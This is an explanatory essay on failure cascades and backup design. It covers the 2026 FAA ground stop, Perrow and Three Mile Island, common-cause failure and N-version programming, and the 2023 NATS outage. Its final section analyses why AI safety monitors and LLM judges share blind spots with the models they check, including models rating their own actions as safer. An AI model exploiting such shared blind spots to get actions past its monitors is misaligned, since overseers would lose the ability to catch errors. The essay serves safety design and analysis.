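# Failure Cascades in Safety Systems and Fallback Design for AI

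## What a failure cascade is and what a fallback does

A failure cascade is a sequence in which one failure causes or exposes further failures in connected parts. Engineers have seen cascades in power grids, nuclear plants and computer networks, and now see them in systems that run on artificial intelligence (AI). A fallback is what a system does when its normal way of working fails or can no longer be trusted. Both occurred on 13 November 2026, when a fault in a telecommunications network led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, to stop departures nationwide.

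### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

That Friday afternoon a technician from L3Harris, the company that owns and operates the FAA's network, was installing a new router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, as part of a long programme to replace copper wire with optical fibre. The network began to carry about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, more than its ageing equipment could handle. According to the agency's account in Halldale Group's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), the overload disrupted radar feeds and communication with aircraft at 17 of the 22 centres that manage long-distance traffic, and the instability spread to several of the facilities that guide aircraft near airports.

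The FAA halted departures from about 3:30 p.m. until 8:15 p.m. Eastern time, the longest nationwide stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the stop began, and all of them landed safely. Operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, 9,082 of them at major airlines, though the FAA cautions that the stop did not directly cause every cancellation. The disruption affected more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026).

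Almost three weeks later, the people responsible still disagreed about the cause. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a House committee on 1 December that the trouble went back to 21 October, when a first attempt to install the router failed. According to NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026), he testified that the technician who returned on 13 November did not know that a fault in the main fibre line was keeping the router from configuring properly, and forced the change through, setting off "a cascading event on a backup copper line". ABC News' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (2026) reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators the next day that L3Harris had misconfigured the router, causing a loop of data. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent switch from copper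 to fibre. Juniper, which made the router at El Dorado, replied that its device "functioned as it was configured by the installer", according to Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026).

Each of these parties has an interest in how the outage is explained. The FAA blames its old network, not its modernisation work, for the instability, but a modernisation job triggered it, and after the outage Duffy nearly doubled the agency's funding request, to $50 billion. The physical evidence is stronger than the parties' explanations. Investigators found excess traffic at two places, El Dorado and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and the network stabilised once L3Harris blocked both. The FAA then switched off the broadcast function on the routers where the flooding began, and on about 60 similar ones as a precaution.

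Nobody has found a link to AI. The question arose because the FAA had extended an AI-supported planning tool called SMART to the airspace of all 22 centres on 10 November, three days before the stop. *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026) reports that officials and the tool's maker, Air Space Intelligence, denied any connection. Those denials also come from interested parties, but the FAA says that SMART does not feed the air traffic control system, and blocking two sites ended the flood, which also suggests that SMART was not involved.

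### The event in engineering terms

A router in Arkansas disturbed 17 centres because of *tight coupling*, meaning a connection with so little slack in time, capacity or alternatives that trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. Duffy faulted L3Harris for taking too long to find and contain the source. A slower flood or quicker tracing might have left time to block the two sites before controllers lost data.

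Air traffic control has plenty of *redundancy*, meaning more than one component able to do the same job. Some of it has *diversity*, which is redundancy whose components are built differently, so that they are less likely to fail from the same cause. A copper line backing up a fibre line is an example, because damp that corrodes copper does not corrode glass. Moving traffic from the fibre to the copper would be *failover*, a switch to another component that does the same job in the same way. On Bedford's account, none of this helped, because the forced configuration of one router let the flood escape through the backup line. Radar and radio then faltered together. This was a *common-cause failure*, in which several components fail from one shared cause. Shared causes make joint failure much more likely than one would expect from the components' separate failure rates.

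Nobody was hurt, because aviation also relies on *defence in depth*, the use of successive safety measures that must all fail before harm occurs. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working. The next safeguard was what Duffy called "well-known procedures" for landing aircraft in such circumstances, which *Why a problem on the ground can affect flights* (Bohrer and D'Innocenzio, 2026) mentions in its account of the day. The third was the ground stop, which kept more aircraft from taking off.

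The stop worked as a fallback because an aircraft on the ground is in a *safe state*, a condition it can remain in without causing harm. An aircraft at cruising height has no safe state until it lands. (For an automated road vehicle, the related term is *minimal risk condition*, the stopped or otherwise stable condition it should reach when it cannot continue its trip.) So the FAA stopped departures, kept landings going, and let life-saving, law-enforcement and military flights continue. This is an example of *graceful degradation*, in which a system loses functions in planned steps and keeps the most important ones longest.

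Permission to depart is a protective check. When such a check stops working, an agency can *fail open*, letting everything through, or *fail closed*, blocking everything. The FAA failed closed, except for the exempted flights. In its question-and-answer page, *Nationwide Ground Stop*, the FAA says it acted "out of an abundance of caution". The decision stranded passengers over a weekend, but the alternative was to send up more aircraft while controllers could see and hear them only intermittently.

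### Perrow and Three Mile Island

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow set out the best-known theory of why such sequences happen. He had studied the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania for the presidential commission that investigated it.

In the early hours of 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Emergency pumps started, but a maintenance crew had left the valves on their lines closed, and a tag on the control panel covered one of the indicator lights. Pressure in the reactor rose. A relief valve opened to release it, then stuck open. The operators thought it had shut, because the light on their panel showed only that the electrical command to close had been sent, not the valve's position. Perrow stressed that all of this took thirteen seconds. Cooling water escaped through the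 valve for more than two hours. When the emergency injection system came on automatically, the operators throttled it back, because a gauge showed a high water level and they had been trained to avoid overfilling. About half of the core melted. The containment building held, and little radiation escaped.

The commission laid much of the blame on the operators. Perrow concluded instead that the accident followed from the way the system was built. Each failure was small and familiar, and the designers had provided for each one separately. But nobody had provided for the combination, and the operators could not have understood it from their instruments. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, not because they happen often.

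Complex interactions and tight coupling make a system prone to failure cascades. Where interactions are *linear*, as on an assembly line, parts affect one another in an expected order, and a breakdown is visible where it happens. Where they are *complex*, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot readily see. In a loosely coupled system, people can wait, change the order of steps or find a substitute. A tightly coupled system allows little delay and often has only one way of reaching its goal, and any buffers are those its designers planned in advance.

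| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Rail transport | Nuclear plants |
| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing | Universities |

Systems in the top right-hand corner combine unexpected interactions with little slack, so surprises arise and there is no time to work them out. A university also has unexpected interactions, but if a lecturer falls ill, somebody else can teach the class next week. A railway has little slack, but the effects of a blocked line are predictable.

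Perrow thought that systems with both complex interactions and tight coupling are also hard to manage, because they have conflicting needs. Complex interactions need people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, but tight coupling needs fast, drilled obedience to a plan made in advance. An organisation cannot easily have both, so better management can reduce the number of accidents in such a system but not eliminate them. He concluded that society should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons, but he put air traffic control among the systems that modest effort could improve further.

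Perrow also argued that more safety equipment is not always the remedy, because each safety device is another component that can fail and is connected to the rest of the system. At Three Mile Island, the leak ran through a relief valve meant to protect the reactor. Perrow also described a 1966 accident at the Fermi reactor near Detroit, where a piece of metal lining, added late in the design as an extra safety measure, came loose, blocked the flow of coolant and caused part of the fuel to melt. Even a device that works may do less good than its designers hoped, because operators may use the added safety margin to run faster or in worse weather. The backup copper line at El Dorado fits the pattern, if Bedford's account is right.

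### Reason's layers

Most safety professionals picture accidents the way the British psychologist James Reason did. In *Human Error* (1990) and later work, he described an organisation's defences as a row of layers with holes in them, like slices of Swiss cheese. A hazard does harm only when holes in every layer line up. The holes open, close and move. Some come from *active failures*, which are slips and violations by people at the controls, and others from *latent conditions*, which are weaknesses that designers, managers or maintenance crews left behind, sometimes years earlier.

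On this reading, the technician committed the active failure by forcing the configuration. The latent conditions were an undetected fault in the fibre, a network that let one router's messages spread so far, and a crew that, Duffy told the Senate, lacked adequate equipment to monitor for problems. Punishing the technician would not fix any of these conditions.

Reason's picture shows why several safety measures are better than one. Perrow argued that adding a measure can also create weaknesses in the existing ones, which is easy to miss in the picture because the slices look independent. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described another problem, which he called the fallacy of defence in depth. While the remaining layers hold, a failed layer causes no visible harm, so nobody discovers the failure. At Three Mile Island, for example, nobody noticed that the valves were shut until the water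 was needed.

### The dispute over Perrow's theory

Even if accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems are inevitable, some organisations have been remarkably good at delaying them. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study what they called high-reliability organisations, including US Navy aircraft carriers, an electricity company and the FAA's air traffic control. On the carriers they found a way round Perrow's managerial trap. Routine work followed the chain of command, but when the pace rose, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, and even junior sailors could halt a landing. Constant training and deliberate overlap between jobs made this possible. The group claimed only that these organisations had managed this, not that any organisation could.

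The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two views against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the record of American nuclear weapons. The military had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, and it had never had an accidental nuclear detonation, but Sagan found a long list of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence and set off the sabotage alarm, which was connected to other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so it signalled nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them. The intruder was probably a bear. In this case, a safety device started the dangerous sequence. Sagan also found that secrecy and fear of blame kept the military from learning much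 from such episodes, which weakens the argument that reliable organisations improve with experience.

His evidence does not settle the matter, because Perrow takes a close call that somebody stopped as proof of danger, while the Berkeley group takes it as proof that the last defence worked. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued with several colleagues in 2009 that the two camps had often talked past each other, since the celebrated organisations mostly ran systems with a good deal of slack. An aircraft carrier can wave off a landing, and air traffic control keeps aircraft well apart so that one problem does not cause another. The FAA's ability to stop departures is the same kind of slack, but the telecommunications network underneath had much less of it.

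Perrow admitted that he had placed systems on his chart by judgement, because no reliable way of measuring either property existed. The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins objected in 1999 that this makes the theory hard to refute, since after an accident one can always find that the coupling was tight. Hopkins later examined Three Mile Island, Perrow's central case. In September 1977 the same kind of relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. An engineer at the company that had built both reactors urged it to warn its customers, but the warning did not reach Three Mile Island. On this evidence, the accident was more a failure to pass on a known lesson than a surprise. Perrow responded to such criticism by narrowing his claim. He agreed that most disasters, including Bhopal and the space shuttle Challenger,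 come from ordinary neglect by managers, and that only a minority are normal accidents in his sense. This is reasonable, but it means that the theory explains fewer accidents than its reputation suggests.

Leveson's own objection is more basic. She doubts that failure is the right place to start. Her 2004 model treats safety as a matter of control. Designers, managers, operators and software each have to keep the system within certain limits, and an accident happens when that control is inadequate, whether or not anything breaks. Her standard example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the software mistook a jolt from the unfolding legs for touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The sensors and the software did what their specifications required, so a search for failed components would have found none.

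The rival explanations of the ground stop illustrate this distinction. Bedford's is that a component broke and the damage spread, while L3Harris's is that two kinds of working router were incompatible and flooded the network they shared. If L3Harris is right, this was the kind of accident Leveson describes, and no number of spare routers would have prevented it. A broken fibre needs testing and repair, but an incompatibility needs a rule about what may be connected to what, and someone responsible for enforcing it. Perrow's warning still applies to that rule and its enforcers, since every control is one more part that can go wrong.

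### Where AI belongs in the scheme

In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) placed the AI of late 2022 on Perrow's chart among systems with complex interactions but loose coupling, such as universities. They expected future AI to become tightly coupled as well, like nuclear plants. They considered the interactions complex because engineers had lost checkpoints. Early translation programs worked in separate steps, and engineers could check the output of each before passing it on, but a neural network that does the whole job at once has no intermediate output to check in this way. They judged the coupling to be loose because few systems at that date joined models together.

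They added two properties to Perrow's two. The first is availability. Anyone with modest skills can run a model, whereas very few people can build a reactor, so AI failures can start in many more places. The second is incompleteness, which means that a model is accurate only up to a certain level and may do badly on inputs unlike its training data.

They also named developments that would tighten the coupling. The most important has already happened, as models now routinely use other models' output. Anthropic's research assistant, as the company's engineers described it in June 2025, had a lead agent that split up a question and gave the parts to several other agents. The lead agent waited for each group to finish before continuing, so one slow agent could hold up the whole system, which is tight coupling in Perrow's sense. Bianchi and colleagues also noted that some developers used one model's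 output as the reward for training another. This has since become common practice, and it lets an error in the judging model pass into the model being trained.

Their example of a language model connected to a self-driving car only partly exists. Most carmakers that have added language models use them for conversation and navigation, but a few, such as Li Auto in China, let the driver give spoken instructions to the driving system.

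They also worried about connections to systems on which lives depend. SMART is connected to such a system, though fairly loosely. It draws on 200 streams of data, but a team of specialists passes its recommendations to the FAA's command centre, which passes them to controllers, who may disregard them. How much slack these human steps provide depends on whether people have the time and knowledge to disagree. In October 2026, House Democrats complained that front-line staff had received limited training on the tool, as Ortutay and Funk reported.

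Bianchi and colleagues use "coupling" more broadly than Perrow did, which affects how many of their conditions count as met. They cite children who ordered toys through a voice assistant as a sign of tight coupling between the assistant and a credit card. But a parent can send toys back, and Perrow would have called that slack. Connected parts make a system dangerous in Perrow's sense only when they act faster than anyone can check them, or when their actions cannot be undone. Bianchi and colleagues' own remedy, a screen that asks the user to confirm an operation before the model carries it out, follows from this. Many coding agents have such a step, and many also let the user switch it off to save time.

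## Why backups fail together

The usual argument for backups relies on multiplying failure probabilities. Suppose a main pump and its backup each fail to start once in every hundred attempts. If they fail independently, meaning that one pump's failure doesn't make the other's more likely, both will fail in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of attempts, or once in ten thousand. For n components that each fail independently with probability p, this *product rule* gives pⁿ. It would let a designer make a very reliable system from mediocre pumps by adding more of them. A third pump would reduce the failure rate to one in a million.

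The probability that both pumps fail is always the probability that one fails multiplied by the probability that the other fails *when the first already has*. The product rule leaves the second probability at 0.01, which is correct only if the first failure doesn't change it. At Three Mile Island it was far higher because the closed valves blocked every emergency pump, and adding more pumps on those lines would not have delivered more water.

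### The beta-factor model

In the 1970s Karl Fleming, an engineer at the American company General Atomic, proposed a simple correction for nuclear safety systems, which engineers still use. His *beta-factor model* assumes that a fraction β (beta) of each component's failures comes from causes that strike all the components at once, such as a flood, a bad batch of lubricant or a mistake that a technician repeats on every pump. The rest come from causes that affect one component alone. A pump then fails from a shared cause with probability βp, and from a cause of its own with probability (1 − β)p. Two pumps fail together if a shared cause strikes or if each happens to fail by itself, so the probability of joint failure is approximately

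βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, shared causes contribute 0.001 to the probability that both pumps fail, and coincidence contributes 0.009², or 0.000081. The total is about 0.0011, or about eleven times the 0.0001 predicted by the product rule. The table gives the probability that every pump fails, for one, two and three identical pumps.

| Pumps | Product rule | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
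| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0011 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

Under the product rule, a third pump removes 99 per cent of the remaining risk. When β is 0.1, it removes only about 7 per cent, because it protects only against separate failures, which the second pump has already made rare. Adding more pumps cannot bring the total risk below βp. Keeping two pumps and cutting β from 0.1 to 0.01 removes about four-fifths of the risk. The money for a third pump is therefore often better spent on putting the second one in another room, buying it from another maker or having a different crew maintain it.

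Shared causes also matter more as components become more reliable. If β stays at 0.1, pumps that fail once in a thousand attempts will fail together a hundred times as often as the product rule predicts.

Engineers estimate β from records of past failures, or from checklists of how well a design separates its components. For sensors and valves, the method in IEC 61508, an international standard for industrial protection systems, gives values between about 1 and 10 per cent. These figures are rough because joint failures are rare and the records are sparse. The model also assumes that every shared cause disables all the components. A real one might disable only two pumps out of three, so adding a third pump can improve reliability somewhat more than the table shows.

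### Why separate programmers make coinciding errors

Duplicating hardware works well because parts mostly wear out at different times. Eckhardt and colleagues pointed out in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* that this reasoning does not apply to software. A program's faults are there from the start and cause a failure whenever an input exposes them. If an input makes one copy of a program fail, it makes a second copy fail too. For these faults β is 1, and the formula gives p, the same as for a single copy.

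One remedy is to have separate teams write the program from the same specification, then run all the versions side by side and use the majority answer. Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), developed this method, called *N-version programming*, from the 1970s onwards. He conjectured that teams working separately would rarely make errors that showed up at the same point.

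In 1985 David Eckhardt of NASA and Larry Lee showed why keeping the teams apart is not enough. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program by a randomly chosen team fails on input x. The average of θ over all inputs is p, the failure probability of a typical program. Two teams that never communicate do fail independently on any one input, so both fail on x with probability θ(x)². But the average of the squares is larger than the square of the average, and the difference between them is the variance of θ:

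probability that both fail = p² + variance of θ

The variance in difficulty is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose instead that every team's program handles nine-tenths of the inputs correctly, and that one team in ten fails on each input in the remaining tenth. A typical program then fails on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of inputs. The product rule predicts that two programs will fail together on 0.0001 of inputs, but the true figure is 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001, ten times as high. When one program fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too, even if the teams never copied from each other or shared a textbook.

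Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended this result in 1989 to teams that deliberately work by different methods, for example with different algorithms. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, θ_A and θ_B, and the *covariance*, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together, takes the place of the variance:

probability that both fail = p_A × p_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the two programs fail together less often than independent programs would. In the example above, two methods with no hard inputs in common would never fail together. If the methods shared half of their hard inputs, both programs would fail on 0.0005 of inputs. This is half the rate for two programs using the same method, but five times the rate given by the product rule.

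When two methods are equally good, a pair of programs that uses both is on average at least as reliable as a pair that uses only one. But if one method is much worse, two programs written by the better method may be more reliable than the mixed pair. In practice, nobody can measure θ in advance, so a designer has to guess which differences in method will make different inputs hard. Using a different team or programming language may not be enough.

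### The Knight and Leveson experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same short specification for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with one another and answered their questions only by email, so that nobody picked up an informal hint.

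Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million simulated inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been tested on several million cases.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, including six that never failed. But the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. On some inputs eight programs failed, and a statistical test rejected independence at the 99 per cent level.

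Diversity still reduced the failure rate. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson reported an average failure rate of 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for a group of three deciding by majority, an improvement of about seventeen times. If the failures had been independent, the rate for groups of three would have been about 0.0000015 at most, so the product rule would have underestimated their failure rate by a factor of more than twenty.

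The details fit Eckhardt and Lee's explanation. In a questionnaire, the students largely agreed on which parts of the problem were hardest. Programs often failed together because the same inputs exposed faults that looked unrelated and sat in different parts of the code. The programmers' university and experience made little difference. Every set of correlated failures involved programs from both universities, and one participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience made errors that coincided with those of a student who had none.

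Avizienis and several of his former students criticized Knight and Leveson's experiment. They called it a casual classroom exercise, not the disciplined process they meant by N-version programming. They argued that the problem was small and the 200-case test too lenient. Their own study at UCLA, with a 64-page specification, had found very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA study that had published failure rates. They said the UCLA specification was long because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which removed much of the diversity the method depends on. Counting identical faults also doesn't test for independence, since different faults can cause failures on the same input.

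Another objection was that programs that fail together may still give different wrong answers, so a system could detect the disagreement and stop. This is a fair point wherever a safe state exists. Swedish State Railways, for example, ran two signalling programs near Gothenburg and turned the lights red if the programs disagreed. But the objection does not make the conjecture hold in this experiment. The programs had to produce 241 yes-or-no results for each input, so two programs that were wrong about the same result gave the same wrong answer. When the researchers repeated the vote result by result, the outcome did not change.

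The strongest support came from Eckhardt and colleagues, including John Kelly, one of the critics. They tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence. Groups of three failed about one-thirtieth as often as single programs, so diversity again helped, but less than the product rule implies.

Both experiments used students and fairly small programs, and Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence had failed for their particular problem. They objected to relying on N-version programming for extreme reliability, such as the limit of one failure in a billion hours (about 114,000 years) that US regulators apply to critical aircraft systems, but they did not say that nobody should use it. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at such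 levels. Cheap AI-written code has recently revived experiments with many versions, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports, though AI models can share errors too.

### One flight plan and two identical systems

On 28 August 2023, the system that processes flight plans for UK air traffic control stopped, and so did its backup. The regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), appointed an independent panel to investigate. The CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes the sequence of events.

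NATS, the company that controls aircraft crossing UK airspace, receives flight plans from Eurocontrol, the European coordinating body, which adds intermediate waypoints to each route. A program at NATS's centre in Swanwick then extracts the UK part of the route for the controllers. At 08:32 the program received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. It found the point where the aircraft would enter UK airspace and searched for the point where it would leave. It rejected two candidates that Eurocontrol had added, because they were not in the airline's original plan. Eurocontrol had also added the next candidate, Deauville in northern France, whose code is DVL. The original plan did contain DVL, but there it stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The program accepted the match, so its data showed the aircraft leaving UK airspace hours before entering it.

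The manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, had designed the program to shut down when it could not reconcile data, so that controllers would never receive a corrupt route. The program shut down, and the backup immediately took over, received the same flight plan and shut down for the same reason. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

NATS's two systems had separate equipment rooms, power supplies and data feeds, but they ran the same software on identical hardware. In the beta-factor model, NATS had worked to lower β for fires and power cuts but left it at 1 for software faults.

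The failure was also hard to repair because of how the program interacted with the switch that fed it plans, though both were working as designed. The switch removed each plan from its queue only after the program confirmed processing it, so the Paris plan stayed at the front. Whenever engineers restarted the program, the switch sent the plan again and the program shut down again.

### Why four hours were not enough

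NATS had a four-hour buffer because the system that displays flight data to controllers always held the next four hours of plans, so at first controllers lost nothing. But stored plans go out of date as aircraft change speed, height or route, and staff now had to enter every change by hand. With seven terminals, they could enter about 60 plans an hour, while the program normally handled 700 to 800 in a busy hour. NATS estimates that staff can no longer keep up with the changes after about two hours, so only about half of the buffer was usable at full traffic.

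Meanwhile the engineers tried one level of support after another. Those on site restarted the software without success. The on-call specialist, who was at home because of the holiday, first tried to help remotely. He or she then took an hour and a half to reach Swanwick for a full restart, which also failed. Nobody contacted Frequentis Comsoft until 12:39, seven minutes after the stored plans had run out. Its engineers knew how the switch and the program interacted, and within about half an hour they worked out that they could move the troublesome message into a separate queue. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27.

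NATS had begun limiting traffic to 360 flights an hour at 11:00. It cut the limit to 60 at 12:30 and to 30 at 13:00, and lifted the last restrictions at 18:03. NATS found no safety incidents in its own investigation, so the fallback protected aircraft. But the CAA's *Recommendations from the Independent Review* (2025) reports more than 1,600 cancelled flights, over 700,000 affected passengers and costs of up to £100 million.

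A bigger buffer would probably not have helped much because, as NATS argues, most of the extra plans it stored would be out of date. Calling the manufacturer earlier looks more useful. Once the manufacturer was involved, restoring the system took less than two hours, so a call in the first half-hour might have avoided most of the restrictions.

### What NATS changed

NATS immediately added a filter to catch similar flight plans before they reached the program. In September 2023 it installed corrected software that no longer searches for an exit before the entry point. It also trained staff to recover from the same fault and began to set clearer triggers for calling in more expert help. These measures address this fault and the slow repair, but both systems would still share any other fault in the software they both run.

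The panel questioned NATS at length about this. NATS replied that the backup was mainly there to cover hardware failures, and that a second program would be expensive to develop and prove safe. It reserves diverse software for its most critical systems, such as radar and radio. Knight and Leveson's results give NATS's position some support. Waypoints that share a name are a hard case that two teams might both get wrong, and Frequentis Comsoft had missed it even though NATS's design document described it.

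However, a backup running the original 2018 version of the program would have survived the Paris plan. In June 2024, a NATS engineer ran the plan through that version in a simulator. It lacked the same logic, but a separate check detected that the result was nonsensical, set the plan aside for manual handling and let the program continue with the others. Frequentis Comsoft had left the check out when it rewrote the software in 2021, and NATS had not known about it. A backup with the older code would still have lacked the 2021 changes for newly reorganised airspace over Scotland.

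The panel thought NATS could have had much of this protection without a second program, by quarantining any flight plan that stopped the primary. NATS objected that the software could not tell whether the fault lay in one plan or many, and Frequentis Comsoft warned that losing a message could corrupt later updates to the same flight. These objections are weaker now because the 2018 version turned out to do almost exactly what the panel wanted. Frequentis Comsoft also conceded that, with hindsight, the design should not have sent the backup the same data that had just stopped the primary.

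NATS's follow-up had not dealt with software diversity, so the panel recommended that NATS review its policy and explain which systems have diverse software. The CAA recorded that review as complete in December 2025, and its *Addendum* (2026) closed the last of the panel's 34 recommendations in June 2026. Neither document describes the new policy or states whether the flight-plan backup still runs the same program as the primary.

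## Weaknesses that AI safeguards share

NATS's backup failed because it ran the same software as the primary. AI developers take a similar risk when they use one language model to check another, since the checker may miss the first model's mistakes.

### What the layers have in common

A developer usually puts several safeguards around a language model. Safety training makes the model less likely to produce harmful output. Filters screen users' requests and the model's replies. A monitor, often a second language model, reads the replies or an AI agent's proposed actions and flags suspicious ones, which people may then review. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both appeal to defence in depth. As with backup pumps, how much protection each extra layer adds depends on which weaknesses it shares with the others.

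*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists six things that two AI components can share: training data, a base model, a training procedure and vendor, the surrounding tools and prompts, the method of checking, and the standard they check against. A monitor adapted from the model it watches shares nearly all of these with that model. A monitor bought from another company may still have been trained on much of the same public text. If the safety training, the filter and the human reviewers all follow one written policy, none of them is likely to catch a harm that the policy overlooks. Layers can also share infrastructure, so one outage can disable both a filter and a monitor that run on the same provider's service.

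### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often language models make the same mistakes. It uses the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from a Stanford leaderboard. Good models agree mostly because they are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. On the Stanford questions, which have three wrong options each, the average pair did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third by chance. On the Hugging Face questions, the average pair did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent by chance.

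Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more often. Accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on more than 99 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, though neither company has announced any connection between them.

Some of these shared errors come from mistakes in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 hard questions, and found seven on which at least 36 models chose the same answer and were marked wrong. In six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Seven questions are too few to explain averages like those above, but they show that models' agreement on an answer marked wrong isn't always a shared fault.

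Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of similarity called CAPA, which corrects for accuracy:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if they erred independently, so a CAPA of 0 means independence and 1 means complete agreement. For example, two models that each get 90 per cent of four-option questions right would agree on about 81 per cent of them by chance. If they actually agree on 90 per cent, their CAPA is about 0.46. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each option. The researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one with other developers' models in its band. Similarity rose with accuracy, and harder questions explained little of the rise.

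They also had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them. A large Qwen model, made by Alibaba, judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model from Meta 67 per cent, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, similarity and marks were still correlated, with coefficients between 0.35 and 0.65. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this bias arises because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake.

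Goel and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that similarity causes the bias. Both studies also rely mainly on exam questions, and answering those is different from deciding whether an agent's action is safe.

Coding agents often review their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) showed ten models the same action either as something the model had just done or in a fresh conversation. Models tended to rate the action as safer or more correct when it was presented as their own. In one coding test, ratings given in a fresh conversation scored 0.99 at separating working from faulty code, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the model rated its code in the same reply that produced it, the score fell to 0.89. In another test, the bias made a model five times more likely to approve insecure code.

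Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, but having it review the action in the same conversation mattered more, especially when the model had actually produced the action. Developers who test a monitor on stored examples will therefore tend to overrate the monitor. Opening a fresh conversation for the review is an easy remedy for this bias, though the monitor still has the same training as the model it checks.

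### Later tests with newer models

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, assembled nine models from seven companies and asked them whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each item, and the majority label counted as correct. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

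k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With nine judges and the measured φ of 0.39, the effective number of independent judges is about 2.2. Adding more similar judges cannot raise this number above 1/φ, or about 2.6, much as shared causes limit the benefit of extra pumps in the beta-factor model. The panel was right on 72.0 per cent of items and its best member on 71.8 per cent, whereas a majority vote of independent judges of the same quality would have been right on about 94 per cent. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time.

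People disagree about many of these items, so "wrong" is a loose term. But even on the items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes. Kohli estimates that human panels are worth about twice as many votes as the models. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference, because errors correlated at about 0.44 within a company and 0.39 between companies.

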